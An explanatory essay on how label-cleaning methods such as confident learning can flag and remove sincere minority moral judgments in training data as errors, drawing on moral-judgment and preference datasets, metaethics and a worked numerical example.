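# How label-cleaning methods can discard minority moral judgments as errors

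## Moral labels and the practice of cleaning them

Label cleaning is a step in preparing data for machine learning. A program searches a dataset for answers that look mistaken and deletes them, changes them or gives them less influence. This makes sense when the answer is a matter of fact, such as which animal appears in a photograph. Researchers also apply it to data about right and wrong, where an unusual answer may be a mistake or what somebody really thinks.

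### Learning from labels

In supervised learning, a program called a model learns from examples. Each example pairs an input, such as a short description of an act, with a label, the answer the model should learn to give, such as "wrong" or "acceptable". Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions are close to the labels. The trained model usually outputs a probability for each possible label. If nine in ten labels on acts of a certain sort are "wrong", a well-fitted model will give "wrong" a probability near 0.9 for the next act of that sort.

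Labels come from annotators, who may be students, experts or, very often, crowdworkers paid a small sum per item. Several annotators may label the same item and disagree. Dataset builders then usually reduce their answers to one label, most often by majority vote, though *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) also lists averaging and letting an expert decide. A majority vote discards the outvoted answers, and the model trains on the majority label as if it were the truth. This can make the labels inconsistent, because two sentences with much the same content may end up with opposite majority labels even though the individual annotators answered systematically.

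In *The Consensus Trap*, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) review 346 papers on annotation from 2020 to 2025 and call majority vote the standard practice. They are critical of it, but one result they report is hard to dismiss. When researchers changed the make-up of a simulated jury of annotators, 14% of the verdicts on whether a comment was toxic changed.

### What cleaning does to a label

Some labels are slips, where an annotator misreads a sentence or clicks the wrong button and would take the answer back on a second look. Others are dissenting labels, which are sincere, considered answers that differ from what most annotators would give. Slips and dissenting labels look the same in the dataset.

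The classic method for finding mislabelled examples comes from *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data* (Brodley and Friedl, 2011; first published in 1999). Brodley and Friedl split a dataset into parts, trained several models on all the parts but one, and had each model predict the labels in the part left out. A prediction that differed from the recorded label counted as a vote against that label. A strict filter removed an example only if every model voted against its label, while a looser one required more than half. On five datasets, filtering improved accuracy significantly when up to 30% of the labels were wrong. Confident learning, the subject of MIT's lecture *Label Errors and Confident Learning*, is a later method that also compares predictions with recorded labels. Brodley and Friedl list subjectivity among the causes of labelling error and say such errors are to be expected in fields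 where experts disagree.

Once a program has flagged a label, it can do three things with it:

- It can delete the example. A milder version, which George, Nodet and colleagues (2024), in *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models*, describe in their survey of the field, keeps the text and discards only the label.
- It can flip the label to the answer the model prefers.
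- It can down-weight the example, so that it pulls less on the model during training. Deletion is the limiting case, since, as *Deep Learning Classification With Noisy Labels* (2020) notes, an example with zero weight has no effect.

Suppose a dataset holds 100 descriptions of nearly the same act, each with one label, and 90 labels are "acceptable" while 10 are "wrong". A model that fits the data well will put the chance of "wrong" at about 10%. Deleting or flipping the ten labels lowers that chance to about zero, and flipping them also records ten people who labeled the act wrong as approving of it. Halving their weight lowers the chance to about 5%. Each of these changes is an improvement if the ten labels were slips, but if they were objections, it removes some or all of the model's evidence that anyone objects.

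### Verdicts, value tags and preferences

The simplest moral label is a verdict on an act. *Aligning AI with Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 examples that tests how well language models predict widely shared moral judgments. In the part on commonsense morality, the model reads a first-person account and predicts whether the narrator clearly should not have done what they did. One account, labelled "clearly in the wrong", comes from a narrator who has been out of work for a year and sits in a public library until six every evening so that family and friends will believe the narrator has a job. Another, labelled "not clearly in the wrong", comes from a narrator who quarrelled with a phone-shop worker who would not stop praising the iPhone, and later learned that the shop had fired the worker over it.

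These verdicts show more agreement than moral opinion does in general, because Hendrycks and colleagues excluded contested cases. They kept divisive topics such as mercy killing and capital punishment out of the short scenarios, which crowdworkers wrote. Five other workers then relabelled each scenario, and the researchers kept it only if at least four agreed. The long scenarios came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers kept a post only if it had at least 100 votes and at least 95% of them were for the same verdict, counting each upvote on a comment as a vote for that comment's verdict. They also removed highly political and highly sexual posts.

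The Reddit rule is much stricter than the five-worker rule. If 30% of people would dissent on a scenario and the five workers are a random draw, four or more of them will still agree a little over half the time, so many contested scenarios enter the dataset with a single verdict and no record of the disagreement. The Reddit rule excludes a post if even one vote in ten went against the rest. Hendrycks and colleagues set aside about 1,000 contentious posts, without verdicts, to test whether models could recognise controversy, but the votes on these were split close to evenly, with 40% to 60% on a side. A long scenario on which a fifth of the votes dissented therefore appears in neither collection, and the researchers did not save the raw data.

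These choices suited the researchers' aim of measuring everyday moral understanding, and they state that the dataset is not for dilemmas or matters on which people significantly disagree. When they had annotators in India relabel the short test scenarios, the majority answers matched the original labels 93.9% of the time, though one would expect a high figure on items selected for agreement. Still, the selection had removed much of the dissent before any cleaning algorithm could be applied.

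*SCRUPLES* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2021) used the same Reddit forum but kept the full tally of judgments for each anecdote, with 626,714 judgments on 32,766 anecdotes. In a sample of the data, 54.4% of judgments put the other party in the wrong, 29.8% put the anecdote's author in the wrong, and 8.9% found nobody at fault. Lourie and colleagues concluded that many situations are naturally divisive, and that a model should predict how opinion divides rather than only which side wins. The tallies can be small, with a median of eight judgments per anecdote, whereas ETHICS required a hundred votes.

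Some annotators tag the moral values a text expresses rather than judging acts. A widely used scheme sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity, each with a virtue and a vice. Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026), in *Learning Moral Diversity*, used a collection of 35,108 tweets tagged by 23 trained annotators, with three to eight annotators on each tweet. Agreement was low to moderate, and lowest for authority, loyalty and purity. A disputed tag does not necessarily show moral dissent, because two annotators with the same moral views may read a short tweet differently. *The Moral Foundations Weibo Corpus* (2024) cautions that training annotators to minimise disagreement only conceals how subjective the task is. *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus* (2022) reports encouraging annotators not to ignore their own beliefs to match others, but still choosing five of the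 original 27 to do the remaining work partly on how well they agreed with the rest.

Preference data are a third form, and they affect chatbots' behaviour most directly. An annotator sees two responses from a language model and chooses one. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, which scores responses, and then train the language model towards high scores. For the harmlessness data in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic asked crowdworkers to provoke a model into harmful answers and pick the more harmful of two. The core dataset has 42,000 of these comparisons. The researchers largely let workers use their own intuitions about what "harmful" means, and they did not filter workers by agreement. Workers agreed with Anthropic's researchers about 63% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Roughly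 20 workers produced about 80% of the data, so an unusual pattern may reflect one person's outlook. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers who judged safety separately from helpfulness agreed with one another on 66.53% of the safety comparisons.

Such low agreement makes cleaning the labels attractive. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compares 13 methods for cleaning preference data. It defines the task as removing or correcting unreliable examples until only reliable ones remain, where a label is unreliable if it ranks the response that is in fact worse above the better one. Under this definition, if two labels conflict, one of them must be unreliable, even if both were carefully considered.

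In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on 161,000 of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, flipped the 25% of labels that differed from its predictions, and used the result as the ground truth for their experiments. They defended this on the practical ground that a language model trained on the flipped labels beat a baseline 55.7% of the time, against 51.0% for one trained on the original human labels. But the judge was another language model, instructed to give the ranking that most humans would give. Such a test can show that flipping brings a model closer to majority taste, but not that the flipped labels were errors.

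### Three senses of "minority"

Writers on this subject use the word "minority" for at least three things, and the argument about dissent goes astray when they run together.

One kind of minority is the annotator who is outvoted on a particular item. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) observes that when a statement may be hateful, annotators from the group it targets often disagree with most other annotators and may know more about the matter.

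A minority judgment can also be a view that few people hold, but an outvoted annotator does not necessarily hold such a view. If 30% of people think an act is wrong and three randomly chosen annotators vote on it, the 30% view will win about one time in five. Any annotator outvoted in those cases holds the view most people hold.

In the remaining sense, a minority judgment is one about a rare case, even if most people agree with it. Breaking into a building is usually wrong, but a firefighter may do it to save someone from a fire, and hardly anybody disagrees. If a dataset contains thousands of burglaries and two firefighters, a model may predict "wrong" for the firefighters and flag their two correct labels as errors. Brodley and Friedl were already worried about discarding such exceptions, and George and colleagues warn that filtering can make a model worse where the data is sparse. This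 is a real defect of cleaning, but it is separate from the argument about dissent, which concerns outvoted annotators and views that few people hold.

Labelling errors are hard to define when a view is rare. George and colleagues imagine an input whose correct description is a mixture, 99% one answer and 1% another, and ask whether an example with the 1% answer is mislabelled. They choose a cut-off and count any less probable label as a mistake, because people who clean data are often interested only in recovering the majority answers. They add that this definition may be a poor fit for fairness work. Applied to moral opinion, it makes a sufficiently rare view an error by definition, however carefully its holder thought it through.

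### The argument against cleaning moral data

The worry about cleaning can now take the form of an argument with four premises.

1. Label cleaning flags labels that the model predicts against.
2. In moral data, many of those labels are dissent, not slips.
3. Some of that dissent is right.
4. A model that learns without it is worse off.

Cleaning moral data therefore risks erasing legitimate disagreement and early moral progress, meaning views that few people hold now but most will later accept. Munir and colleagues make a related complaint that dataset builders treat labels as permanent facts, when the labels only record what people thought at one time.

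The premises need different kinds of evidence. Premise 1 is about algorithms and can be checked by reading how they work. Premise 2 requires counting, and it matters how many labels "many" means. If nineteen of every twenty flagged labels are slips, a better dataset may justify losing the twentieth. Premise 3 needs a standard of moral correctness other than the vote, so anyone who thinks right and wrong are just whatever most people accept will reject it. Premise 4 could be false even if the other three are true, since a language model's training data may include the same dissenting view in books and articles that no one has cleaned.

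Label cleaning can discard minority judgments only if they are still in the data when it begins. In ETHICS, the agreement filter had already removed much of the dissent, so the labels an algorithm flags as errors there are more likely to be real mistakes. The risk is much greater for preference data that nobody has screened for agreement.

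## What could make a moral label wrong

People may call a label an error because it doesn't match the annotator's own view, the dataset's instructions, other people's answers, or the moral truth. A label can match one of these but not another, so two people can argue about whether a flagged label is an error while meaning different things by "error".

### Six kinds of label error

In moral data, "label error" can mean at least six things:

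- A slip, as before, is a label its own author would withdraw on a second look.
- A misunderstanding of the task is an answer to a question the dataset's builder did not mean to ask. An annotator may take "wrong" to mean "illegal", or think that 1 stands for "acceptable" when it stands for "wrong". A second look at the item does not help, because the annotator will give the same answer until somebody explains the task.
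- An insincere answer is one the annotator never believed. They may press the same button all afternoon to finish sooner, or give the answer they think the employer wants.
- A breach of the guideline is a label that departs from the dataset's written rules, whether or not the annotator agrees with those rules.
- A rare view is a sincere, considered answer that few other people would give.
- A moral mistake is a sincere, considered answer that gets the morality of the act wrong.

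Slips, misunderstandings and insincere answers are faults in how an annotator produced a label, while the other three concern the label's content. A faulty process can therefore still produce a label with the right content. An annotator who picks between two answers at random will match any answer key about half the time, and a program that compares labels with predictions is unlikely to flag the labels that match.

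Whether a label is a slip depends on what its author would do later, which researchers can test. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had annotators review their own labels after a month or more, and counted a label as an error if the annotators who gave it no longer accepted any of their reasons for it. This test could mislead on moral questions because the annotators also saw one another's reasons. Someone might withdraw a label because a good argument changed their mind, even though the label accurately recorded what they thought at the time.

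### Recording opinion and enforcing a policy

Which of the six count as errors depends on what the dataset is for. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two purposes. In descriptive annotation, the builder wants to survey people's beliefs and encourages annotators to answer for themselves. A researcher studying opinions about hate speech needs labels of this kind. In prescriptive annotation, the builder writes one view into the guidelines and asks annotators to apply it even if they disagree, which is what a social media company needs when training a model to enforce its content policy.

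They illustrated the difference with a small experiment in which three groups of 20 annotators judged the same 200 Twitter posts. One group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" Another used detailed guidelines to judge whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. A control group also judged whether posts met the criteria, but with only a short definition. Average agreement was 93.7% with the detailed guidelines, 73.9% for personal feelings and 72.5% in the control group. Some of this agreement is due to chance, since people who mostly give the same answer will often agree by accident. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this, with 0 meaning chance agreement and 1 meaning perfect agreement. It was 0.78 with the guidelines, 0.20 for personal feelings and 0.15 in the control group.

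Of the three groups, the control group is the closest to annotators of a moral dataset who are asked "Is this act wrong?" with little guidance. Its members disagreed about as much as the people who answered from personal feeling, and on much the same posts. So, at least for hate speech, people still gave their own opinions when the question was impersonal. Dataset builders who want annotators to apply a common standard have to write it down at some length.

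In a descriptive dataset, a label is wrong only if the annotator slipped, misunderstood the text or the question, or answered insincerely, so a program that deletes rare views makes the survey less accurate. In a prescriptive dataset, a sincere label is also wrong if it breaks the guidelines, as when an annotator thinks the policy is too strict and labels accordingly. Röttger and colleagues suggest using automatic methods to look for such errors, but add that disagreement can also mean that the guidelines are inadequate. Where the guidelines don't cover a case, an annotator who goes against the majority has not broken any rule.

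Much moral data falls between a survey of opinion and the application of a written policy. Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons resemble a survey because the crowdworkers mostly followed their own intuitions, but developers use such comparisons to train a model to behave in one consistent way. Cleaning such data by removing unusual answers enforces a policy that nobody wrote down.

### Labels meant to be right

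A builder may want labels that are morally correct, rather than a survey or a policy. Yeh and Li's definition of an unreliable preference label assumes some such standard of correctness.

Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish predicting moral opinion from applying moral principles. Predicting opinion means estimating $P(j \mid q, \pi)$, the probability that members of a population $\pi$ will give judgment $j$ on question $q$. Applying principles means producing a judgment with a justification that follows from a moral theory $T$ and the relevant features of the case. A model can succeed at one and fail at the other. Suppose 90% of a population thinks eating factory-farmed meat is acceptable, and $T$ is a utilitarian theory that gives animal suffering full weight. A valid derivation from $T$ may well conclude that eating it is wrong, which is a poor prediction of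 that population's answers.

A valid derivation from a moral theory shows that a label is right only if the theory is right. Until someone settles whether it is, the theory works much like a policy written by a philosopher. Kierans and colleagues report that no shared dataset maps moral theories to the rules and verdicts they support, so each benchmark's builders write their own mapping.

Moral realists have the simplest account of what would make a label mistaken. They hold that there are moral facts that do not depend on what anyone thinks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* notes that everyone could wrongly believe a diamond is not made of carbon, but if everyone thought it was worth less than $1,000, it would be worth less than that. For a realist, an act's wrongness is like the diamond's composition, so even a unanimous label can be mistaken. Realism does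 not help anyone find the mistakes, because everyone could be wrong about facts that do not depend on us.

Anti-realists deny that there are objective moral facts, but most of them can still make sense of a mistaken label. Some think that moral facts depend on minds, but not on anyone's actual opinion. On one such theory, an act is wrong if an ideal observer, who knows everything and has no stake in the matter, would disapprove of it. A majority may disagree with this observer and so be mistaken. It is hard to explain, though, why anyone should care about the observer's reaction when others might approve of the same act.

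On another theory of this type, a person's moral label is correct if it matches what they would think if they were fully informed and had reflected fully. People have more reason to care about that, and it makes a moral mistake rather like a slip, except that the annotator would need to reconsider for much longer to notice it. But two annotators might still disagree even if both were fully informed and had reflected fully. "Wrong" would then be the correct label for one and "acceptable" for the other, and it would be hard to say what counts as moral progress.

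Noncognitivists think that moral judgments express attitudes, such as disapproval, and do not state facts. Simon Blackburn's quasi-realism tries to keep this kind of anti-realism while justifying talk of moral truth and error. Egan, in *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error*, considers the proposal that a view is mistaken if its holder would abandon it after some improvement, such as learning more. Egan finds that this covers many cases of error but not fundamental ones, where no improvement would change the person's mind. Quasi-realists can then say that other people are fundamentally wrong but not that they themselves might be, which is awkward if they have to decide which moral labels are correct.

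Error theorists, by contrast, hold that moral statements are meant to describe facts but are never true, because nothing has the property of being wrong or of being morally permissible. They can still clean survey data or enforce a labeling policy, but they cannot use moral truth to sort good labels from bad.

The appeal to reflection also needs an account of good reflection. The dominant one in moral philosophy is John Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts general principles and particular judgments to each other until they agree (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Reflective Equilibrium*). The method starts from considered judgments, which people can make only when they are reasonably well informed, are not frightened or upset, and do not stand to gain or lose by the answer. These conditions are a useful test for labels, and crowdwork may fail it because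 a worker paid a fixed sum per item gains by answering fast.

Rawls would also discard judgments that people make with hesitation. Critics reply that someone with far-right commitments may feel a faint, uncertain pull towards equality, and that Rawls's rule would exclude this feeling before the person could reflect on it and develop it. A dataset builder who keeps only confident labels runs the same risk. Meeting the conditions doesn't guarantee a good answer either, because a person can be informed, calm, disinterested and confident and still be grossly mistaken.

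LaCroix and Luccioni (2022), in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, would give up the aim of correct moral labels. They argue that nobody can build a benchmark for whether an AI system is ethical, and that researchers should talk about values and state whose values they mean. This is good advice for anyone documenting a dataset. If no one can score labels against the moral truth, a cleaning program has no agreed list of moral mistakes to work from, but some labels could still be mistaken.

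### Four test cases

Four imaginary labels show how the definitions differ. The last one concerns a seller who says, "I did not warn the buyer that the brakes were failing."

| Label | As a record of opinion | Under a written policy | As a claim about what is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bored annotator marks returning a lost wallet "wrong" | Error | Error under any likely policy | Error |
| A vegetarian marks eating meat "wrong" | Correct | Depends on the policy | Disputed |
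| An annotator sincerely marks slavery "acceptable" | Correct | Error under any likely policy | Error on nearly every account |
| An annotator misses the "not" and marks the seller's conduct "acceptable" | Error | Error under any likely policy | Error |

A bored annotator's label is a slip if they skimmed the text and would be embarrassed to see their answer again. It is insincere if they are marking everything "wrong" to get through the batch. Their labels on theft and fraud will then be correct under almost any policy, but those labels are no better than the rest as evidence of what the annotator thinks.

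An annotator who misses the "not" in "the seller did not warn the buyer" gives a sincere opinion, but about a seller who did warn the buyer. A sincere label can therefore be wrong if the annotator misunderstood the text. A label's rarity is not a reliable sign of such a mistake, because most annotators may misread a sentence with two or three negations in the same way, leaving the one careful reader in the minority.

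The other two cases are harder. The vegetarian and the annotator who accepts slavery both read the item properly, answered honestly and gave a view they would repeat next week. Both are probably in the minority in most places today. Since neither was careless, and a survey would have to count both, people who want to keep the vegetarian's label and drop the other one are making a moral judgment about which minority views deserve a place in the data. That judgment is easy to defend for slavery, but much less easy for abortion or eating meat.

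How rare a label is also depends on who the annotators are. In a pool drawn from a mainly vegetarian community, most annotators would label eating meat "wrong", and a program that flags unusual answers would flag "not wrong". Choosing different annotators would not change whether eating meat is wrong, unless local opinion settles the question.

### Variation worth keeping and variation worth removing

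Some researchers think that much of what cleaning removes is not error. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, introduced the term "human label variation" for plausible differences between annotators, as opposed to errors such as lapses of attention. These differences may arise because the text is ambiguous, an annotator is unsure, people really disagree, or several answers are correct. Plank prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all be correct.

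This suits ambiguous language better than it suits morality. If someone asked "Everything ok?" replies "I'm just mad at my agent", a reader can reasonably take that as a yes or a no. But the vegetarian and the meat-eater may each think the other is mistaken, and calling their difference variation leaves that out. Someone also has to decide which labels are "plausible". Whether the label accepting slavery is plausible variation or an error is a moral question that Plank's definition leaves open, although Plank does call for more theoretical work on what counts as an error.

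People may also reason in a circle when they decide how much label variation to respect. Gruber, Alber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* that researchers tend to infer that a task is subjective because annotators disagree, and then treat the disagreement as legitimate because the task is subjective.

Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *Position*, go further than Plank did in 2022. By their account, researchers first treated variation as noise to remove and later as a signal that could improve models. They want variation to become a *Selbstzweck*, an end in itself. They still count sloppy work, misread instructions and faults in the labelling software as errors, but they cite evidence that pure error explains fewer than a quarter of the disagreements in two preference datasets. When only one decision is possible, they suggest following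 the courts, which issue a binding ruling by majority vote and publish the dissenting opinions with it.

If variation is an end in itself, a builder has a reason to keep it even when a model trained on majority labels scores better. But Xu, Santosh and Plank argue mostly from consequences. Language models affect their users' decisions and political beliefs, and a dataset that leaves out differences in people's values may lead models to leave them out too. This supports the weaker conclusion that builders have a reason to preserve variation where losing it would do harm. Xu, Santosh and Plank also define errors by their causes, so under their definition the sincere label accepting slavery is variation to preserve.

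One can argue that some moral labels are errors without thinking that minorities are wrong. In *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021) collect evidence that people's judgments vary when they should be identical. Two judges give different sentences for the same crime, and one doctor decides differently in the morning and the afternoon. In the McKinsey Quarterly interview *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, Sibony describes an investment firm that gave its analysts identical data on a company and asked for valuations. On average, any two analysts differed by 44%, and the firm's leaders did not know the gap was so large. If professionals vary this much without noticing, some of the variety in moral labels is surely accidental too.

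*How noisy is your company*, in strategy+business, summarises the three types of noise that Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein distinguish. Level noise is a difference in people's average responses, as when one judge is harsher than another. Pattern noise is a difference in how people respond to specific cases. Occasion noise is inconsistency within one person, as when a radiologist reads the same mammogram differently on different days. Whether variation in moral labels counts as noise depends heavily on the word "should" in the definition. An annotator who calls the same lie "wrong" on Monday and "acceptable" on Thursday, without having thought about it in between, is noisy by their own standards. But the description of pattern noise also fits a vegetarian who is easygoing about everything except meat, and would fit an early opponent of slavery, though both may be consistent by their own standards.

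Sibony says in the interview that variability is sometimes desirable and that noise is only the unwanted part. The examples are mostly of jobs with a shared standard, such as sentencing law, medical fact, or an insurer's pricing. The argument applies well to a dataset used to enforce a written policy, but it applies to a survey only for occasion noise and other lapses, since nobody expects respondents to be interchangeable. A realist can accept that two contradictory labels cannot both be right, but this does not show which one to remove. Kahneman told The Conversation that noise can be identified only in sets of judgments, not in a particular judgment, yet a cleaning program has to pick out particular labels.

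### A model with room for both

Both sides are right about some labels, so it would help to measure how much of the variation is of each sort. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, propose a statistical framework for doing this, with ideas from survey research and psychological testing. They treat a label as a measurement. If there is one true answer for each item, the response of annotator $i$ to item $j$ on occasion $t$ depends on

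$$\mu_j + \beta_j + \rho_i + \sigma_{ijt}$$

Here $\mu_j$ is the true answer, $\beta_j$ is the item's difficulty, $\rho_i$ is the annotator's lasting tendency, such as carelessness or bias, and $\sigma_{ijt}$ covers temporary causes such as tiredness. For labels that are either correct or incorrect, the sum determines the probability of a correct answer.

In a second version, Chew and colleagues allow annotators to have different true answers by replacing $\mu_j$ with $\mu_j + \delta_{ij}$. Here $\mu_j$ is now the population's shared interpretation, and $\delta_{ij}$ is annotator $i$'s stable departure from it. The vegetarian's label and the label accepting slavery differ from the shared interpretation mostly because of $\delta$. The bored annotator's error belongs to $\sigma$ if the boredom is temporary and to $\rho$ if they are always bored. Missing the word "not" belongs to $\sigma$, with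 some $\beta$ if the sentence was hard to read.

Chew and colleagues tried the framework on VariErr, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, in which four annotators had reviewed their own and each other's labels. When the researchers counted departures from the consensus as errors, the odds of an error were about nine times as high for ambiguous items as for others. This is partly because they derived their measure of ambiguity from the annotations themselves. When they counted a label as an error only if the annotator who gave it later rejected it, the result reversed, and the odds were about a third lower for ambiguous items. Annotators tended to stand by their answers to ambiguous items even when others disagreed.

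Who had written a rejected label mattered more than whether it was ambiguous. An annotator one standard deviation above the average had roughly three times the odds of rejecting their own labels. Chew and colleagues take the overall pattern as support for individual truths. That reading is possible, but some annotators may have been careless when they labelled or strict when they reviewed, and with only four annotators, one unusual person can have a large effect. Some pairs of annotators also tended to accept each other's labels. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that such pairs may share a rule of thumb or training, and that their evidence is not proof.

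To separate $\delta$ from $\sigma$, a researcher needs the same person to label the same item more than once, and few datasets have such repeated labels. Even with perfect data, the framework would separate what people think from how reliably they express it, but it has no term for a moral mistake. In a population that accepted slavery, the shared interpretation $\mu_j$ would be "acceptable". A researcher who assumed one truth and took it from the consensus would treat an abolitionist's label as an error, while a researcher who allowed for many truths would treat it as a personal departure.

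## How confident learning picks out label errors

Many datasets have one label per example and no record of who gave it. Confident learning is a method for finding label errors in such data. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, built it from several older techniques and released it as a free software library called cleanlab. It needs only the labels and a model's probabilities for them. The method assumes that each example has one true label, which is a strong assumption for moral judgments.

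### Predictions from a model that has not seen the label

A model can memorise a wrong label in its training data and will then predict that label. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, measured how thoroughly this hides errors. They trained image classifiers until the models had fitted nearly all of the wrong labels. Between 8% and 58% of the labels were wrong, but the models' predictions differed from at most 1.9% of them.

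To avoid this problem, Northcutt and colleagues use cross-validation, as Brodley and Friedl did, and split the data into four parts. Each example's probabilities are then out-of-sample, meaning that they come from a model that never trained on that example. The method works with any model that outputs probabilities.

Such a model was still trained on similar examples, so the probabilities it assigns to an example reflect how common each label is among those similar examples, whatever the example's own label.

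### A threshold for each label

Here, $\hat p_j(x)$ is the out-of-sample probability that example $x$ carries label $j$. If $j$ is the label $x$ has in the dataset, this probability is its self-confidence. Low self-confidence suggests the label may be wrong, but a program needs a rule for deciding when it is low enough to flag.

Confident learning takes its rule from the data. For each label $j$, it averages the self-confidence of all the examples that carry that label:

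$$t_j = \frac{1}{n_j}\sum_{x \text{ labelled } j} \hat p_j(x)$$

Here $n_j$ is the number of examples labelled $j$. The method flags an example labelled $i$ as a possible error if its probability for some other label $j$ is at least $t_j$. In an illustration from Northcutt and colleagues, the threshold is 0.6 for "fox" and 0.8 for "dog". A picture labelled "fox" has a probability of 0.2 for "fox" and 0.9 for "dog". Since 0.9 is above 0.8, the method counts the picture as a dog with the wrong label.

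Confident learning uses a separate threshold for each label, so inflated probabilities for "dog" also raise the threshold for calling something a dog. Flagging every label that is not the model's top choice would be simpler, but models are often surer of some labels than of others, so this rule would find too many errors in favour of the labels they are surest of.

### From counts to deletions

The method next fills in a table called the confident joint. Its entry $C_{ij}$ is the number of examples that carry label $i$ but count as truly $j$:

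$$C_{ij} = \#\{x \text{ labelled } i : \hat p_j(x) \ge t_j \text{ and } \hat p_j(x) \ge \hat p_l(x) \text{ whenever } \hat p_l(x) \ge t_l\}$$

Under the last condition, an example that reaches the thresholds of several labels counts only under the most probable of them. An example that reaches no threshold does not count. Examples on the diagonal, where $i = j$, have labels that the model supports, and those off the diagonal are suspected label errors.

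Because some examples drop out of the count, Northcutt and colleagues scale each row back up to the number of examples that carry its label. This gives the estimated joint distribution:

$$\hat Q_{ij} = \frac{n_i}{n}\cdot\frac{C_{ij}}{\sum_k C_{ik}}$$

Of the $n$ examples, an estimated share $\hat Q_{ij}$ carry label $i$ and should carry label $j$. The scaling assumes that errors are as common among the unclear examples as among the clear ones.

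There are several ways to choose which labels to remove:

- The baseline removes every label that differs from the model's top choice.
- The confident-joint variant removes the examples counted off the diagonal. This is the default in Northcutt and colleagues' paper.
- Prune by class takes the estimated number of errors for each label, $n\sum_{j\neq i}\hat Q_{ij}$, and removes that many examples with the lowest self-confidence.
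- Prune by noise rate does this for each pair of labels. It removes the $n\hat Q_{ij}$ examples labelled $i$ with the largest margin $\hat p_j(x)-\hat p_i(x)$.
- The most cautious combination removes an example only if both pruning rules select it.

Cleanlab's default settings use a different variant from the one in the paper. The default is prune by noise rate, according to the library's *filter* documentation. The code also removes the flag from any label that matches the model's top prediction.

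Northcutt and colleagues then train a new model on what is left. To make up for the missing examples, they multiply the training loss on every remaining example labelled $i$ by

$$w_i = \frac{\sum_k \hat Q_{ki}}{\hat Q_{ii}}$$

The numerator is the estimated share of examples whose true label is $i$, and the denominator is the share that carry $i$ correctly. If the method estimates that some "acceptable" labels in moral data should have been "wrong", it deletes them and transfers their weight to the remaining "wrong" labels, so the dissenters' votes count toward the judgment they disagreed with.

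### Its record on images and documents

Northcutt and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, after changing some labels at random. With 20% of the labels changed, the confident-joint variant found 86% to 88% of the changed labels, and 67% to 70% of the labels it flagged were wrong. A model trained on the cleaned data classified about 91% of test pictures correctly, compared with 78% or 79% for a model trained on all the data. With 40% of the labels changed, the two models classified about 87% and 60% correctly.

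On data with its original labels, the flags were less reliable. People checked 500 of the labels that prune by noise rate had flagged in ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, and found a real problem with 58%, including pictures that fitted two categories. On Amazon product reviews, with a simple text model, most of the top flags looked reasonable except on sarcastic reviews. One customer gave a single star and wrote "Just what the world needs, more generic r&b," but the method predicted five stars. The customer's rating was sincere and correct, but the model could not recognize the sarcasm.

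Researchers still use confident learning in 2026. When Li and colleagues compared it with their own method, 85% of confident learning's flags on image data were right. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) also uses it as a baseline for data cleaning. Confident learning did much worse in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), a study of scanned documents in which human reviewers had found wrong or doubtful labels on 11.8% of 40,000 pages. Depending on the model, 40% to 57% of its flags were right, and it found only 10% to 23% of the bad labels. Almost a third of the pages labelled "letter" had bad labels, and it found about an eighth of those. A model trained on so many pages wrongly labelled "letter" may learn the mistake.

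### Four groups of moral labels

An example with invented numbers shows how the method treats moral disagreement. Annotators have given one label to each of 2,200 descriptions of acts, which fall into four groups of nearly identical cases. Groups A and B are everyday acts, most of them bad in A and harmless in B. Group C is a practice that a few people have begun to defend, and group D is a public controversy. The model sees only the text and predicts each group's label shares exactly.

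| Group | Labelled "wrong" | Labelled "acceptable" | Model's probability of "wrong" | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 100 | 90% | 100 "acceptable" |
| B | 100 | 900 | 10% | 100 "wrong" |
| C | 96 | 4 | 96% | 4 "acceptable" |
| D | 60 | 40 | 60% | None |

The thresholds are the average self-confidence of the 1,156 "wrong" labels and of the 1,044 "acceptable" labels:

$$t_{\text{wrong}} = \frac{900(0.90)+100(0.10)+96(0.96)+60(0.60)}{1156} \approx 0.820$$

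$$t_{\text{acceptable}} = \frac{100(0.10)+900(0.90)+4(0.04)+40(0.40)}{1044} \approx 0.801$$

In groups A and C, the probability of "wrong" is above its threshold of 0.820, so the method flags every "acceptable" label there. In group B, the probability of "acceptable" is 0.90, above its threshold of 0.801, so the method flags every "wrong" label. In group D, the probabilities are 0.60 and 0.40, and neither reaches its threshold, so none of the group's labels enter the count. The method flags 204 of the 2,200 labels, which is every dissenting label outside group D, and it would flag the same 204 if they were all misclicks.

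The other variants differ mainly in how they treat D. Without the thresholds, the baseline also flags D's 40 "acceptable" labels, for a total of 244. Prune by noise rate starts from the estimated joint distribution, which scales the 204 counted errors up to about 214. After removing the dissenting labels in A, B and C, it has to remove a few from D to fill its quota. With the library's default settings, it removes four of D's "acceptable" labels. All 40 have the same score, so the choice of four is arbitrary and depends on how the labels are sorted.

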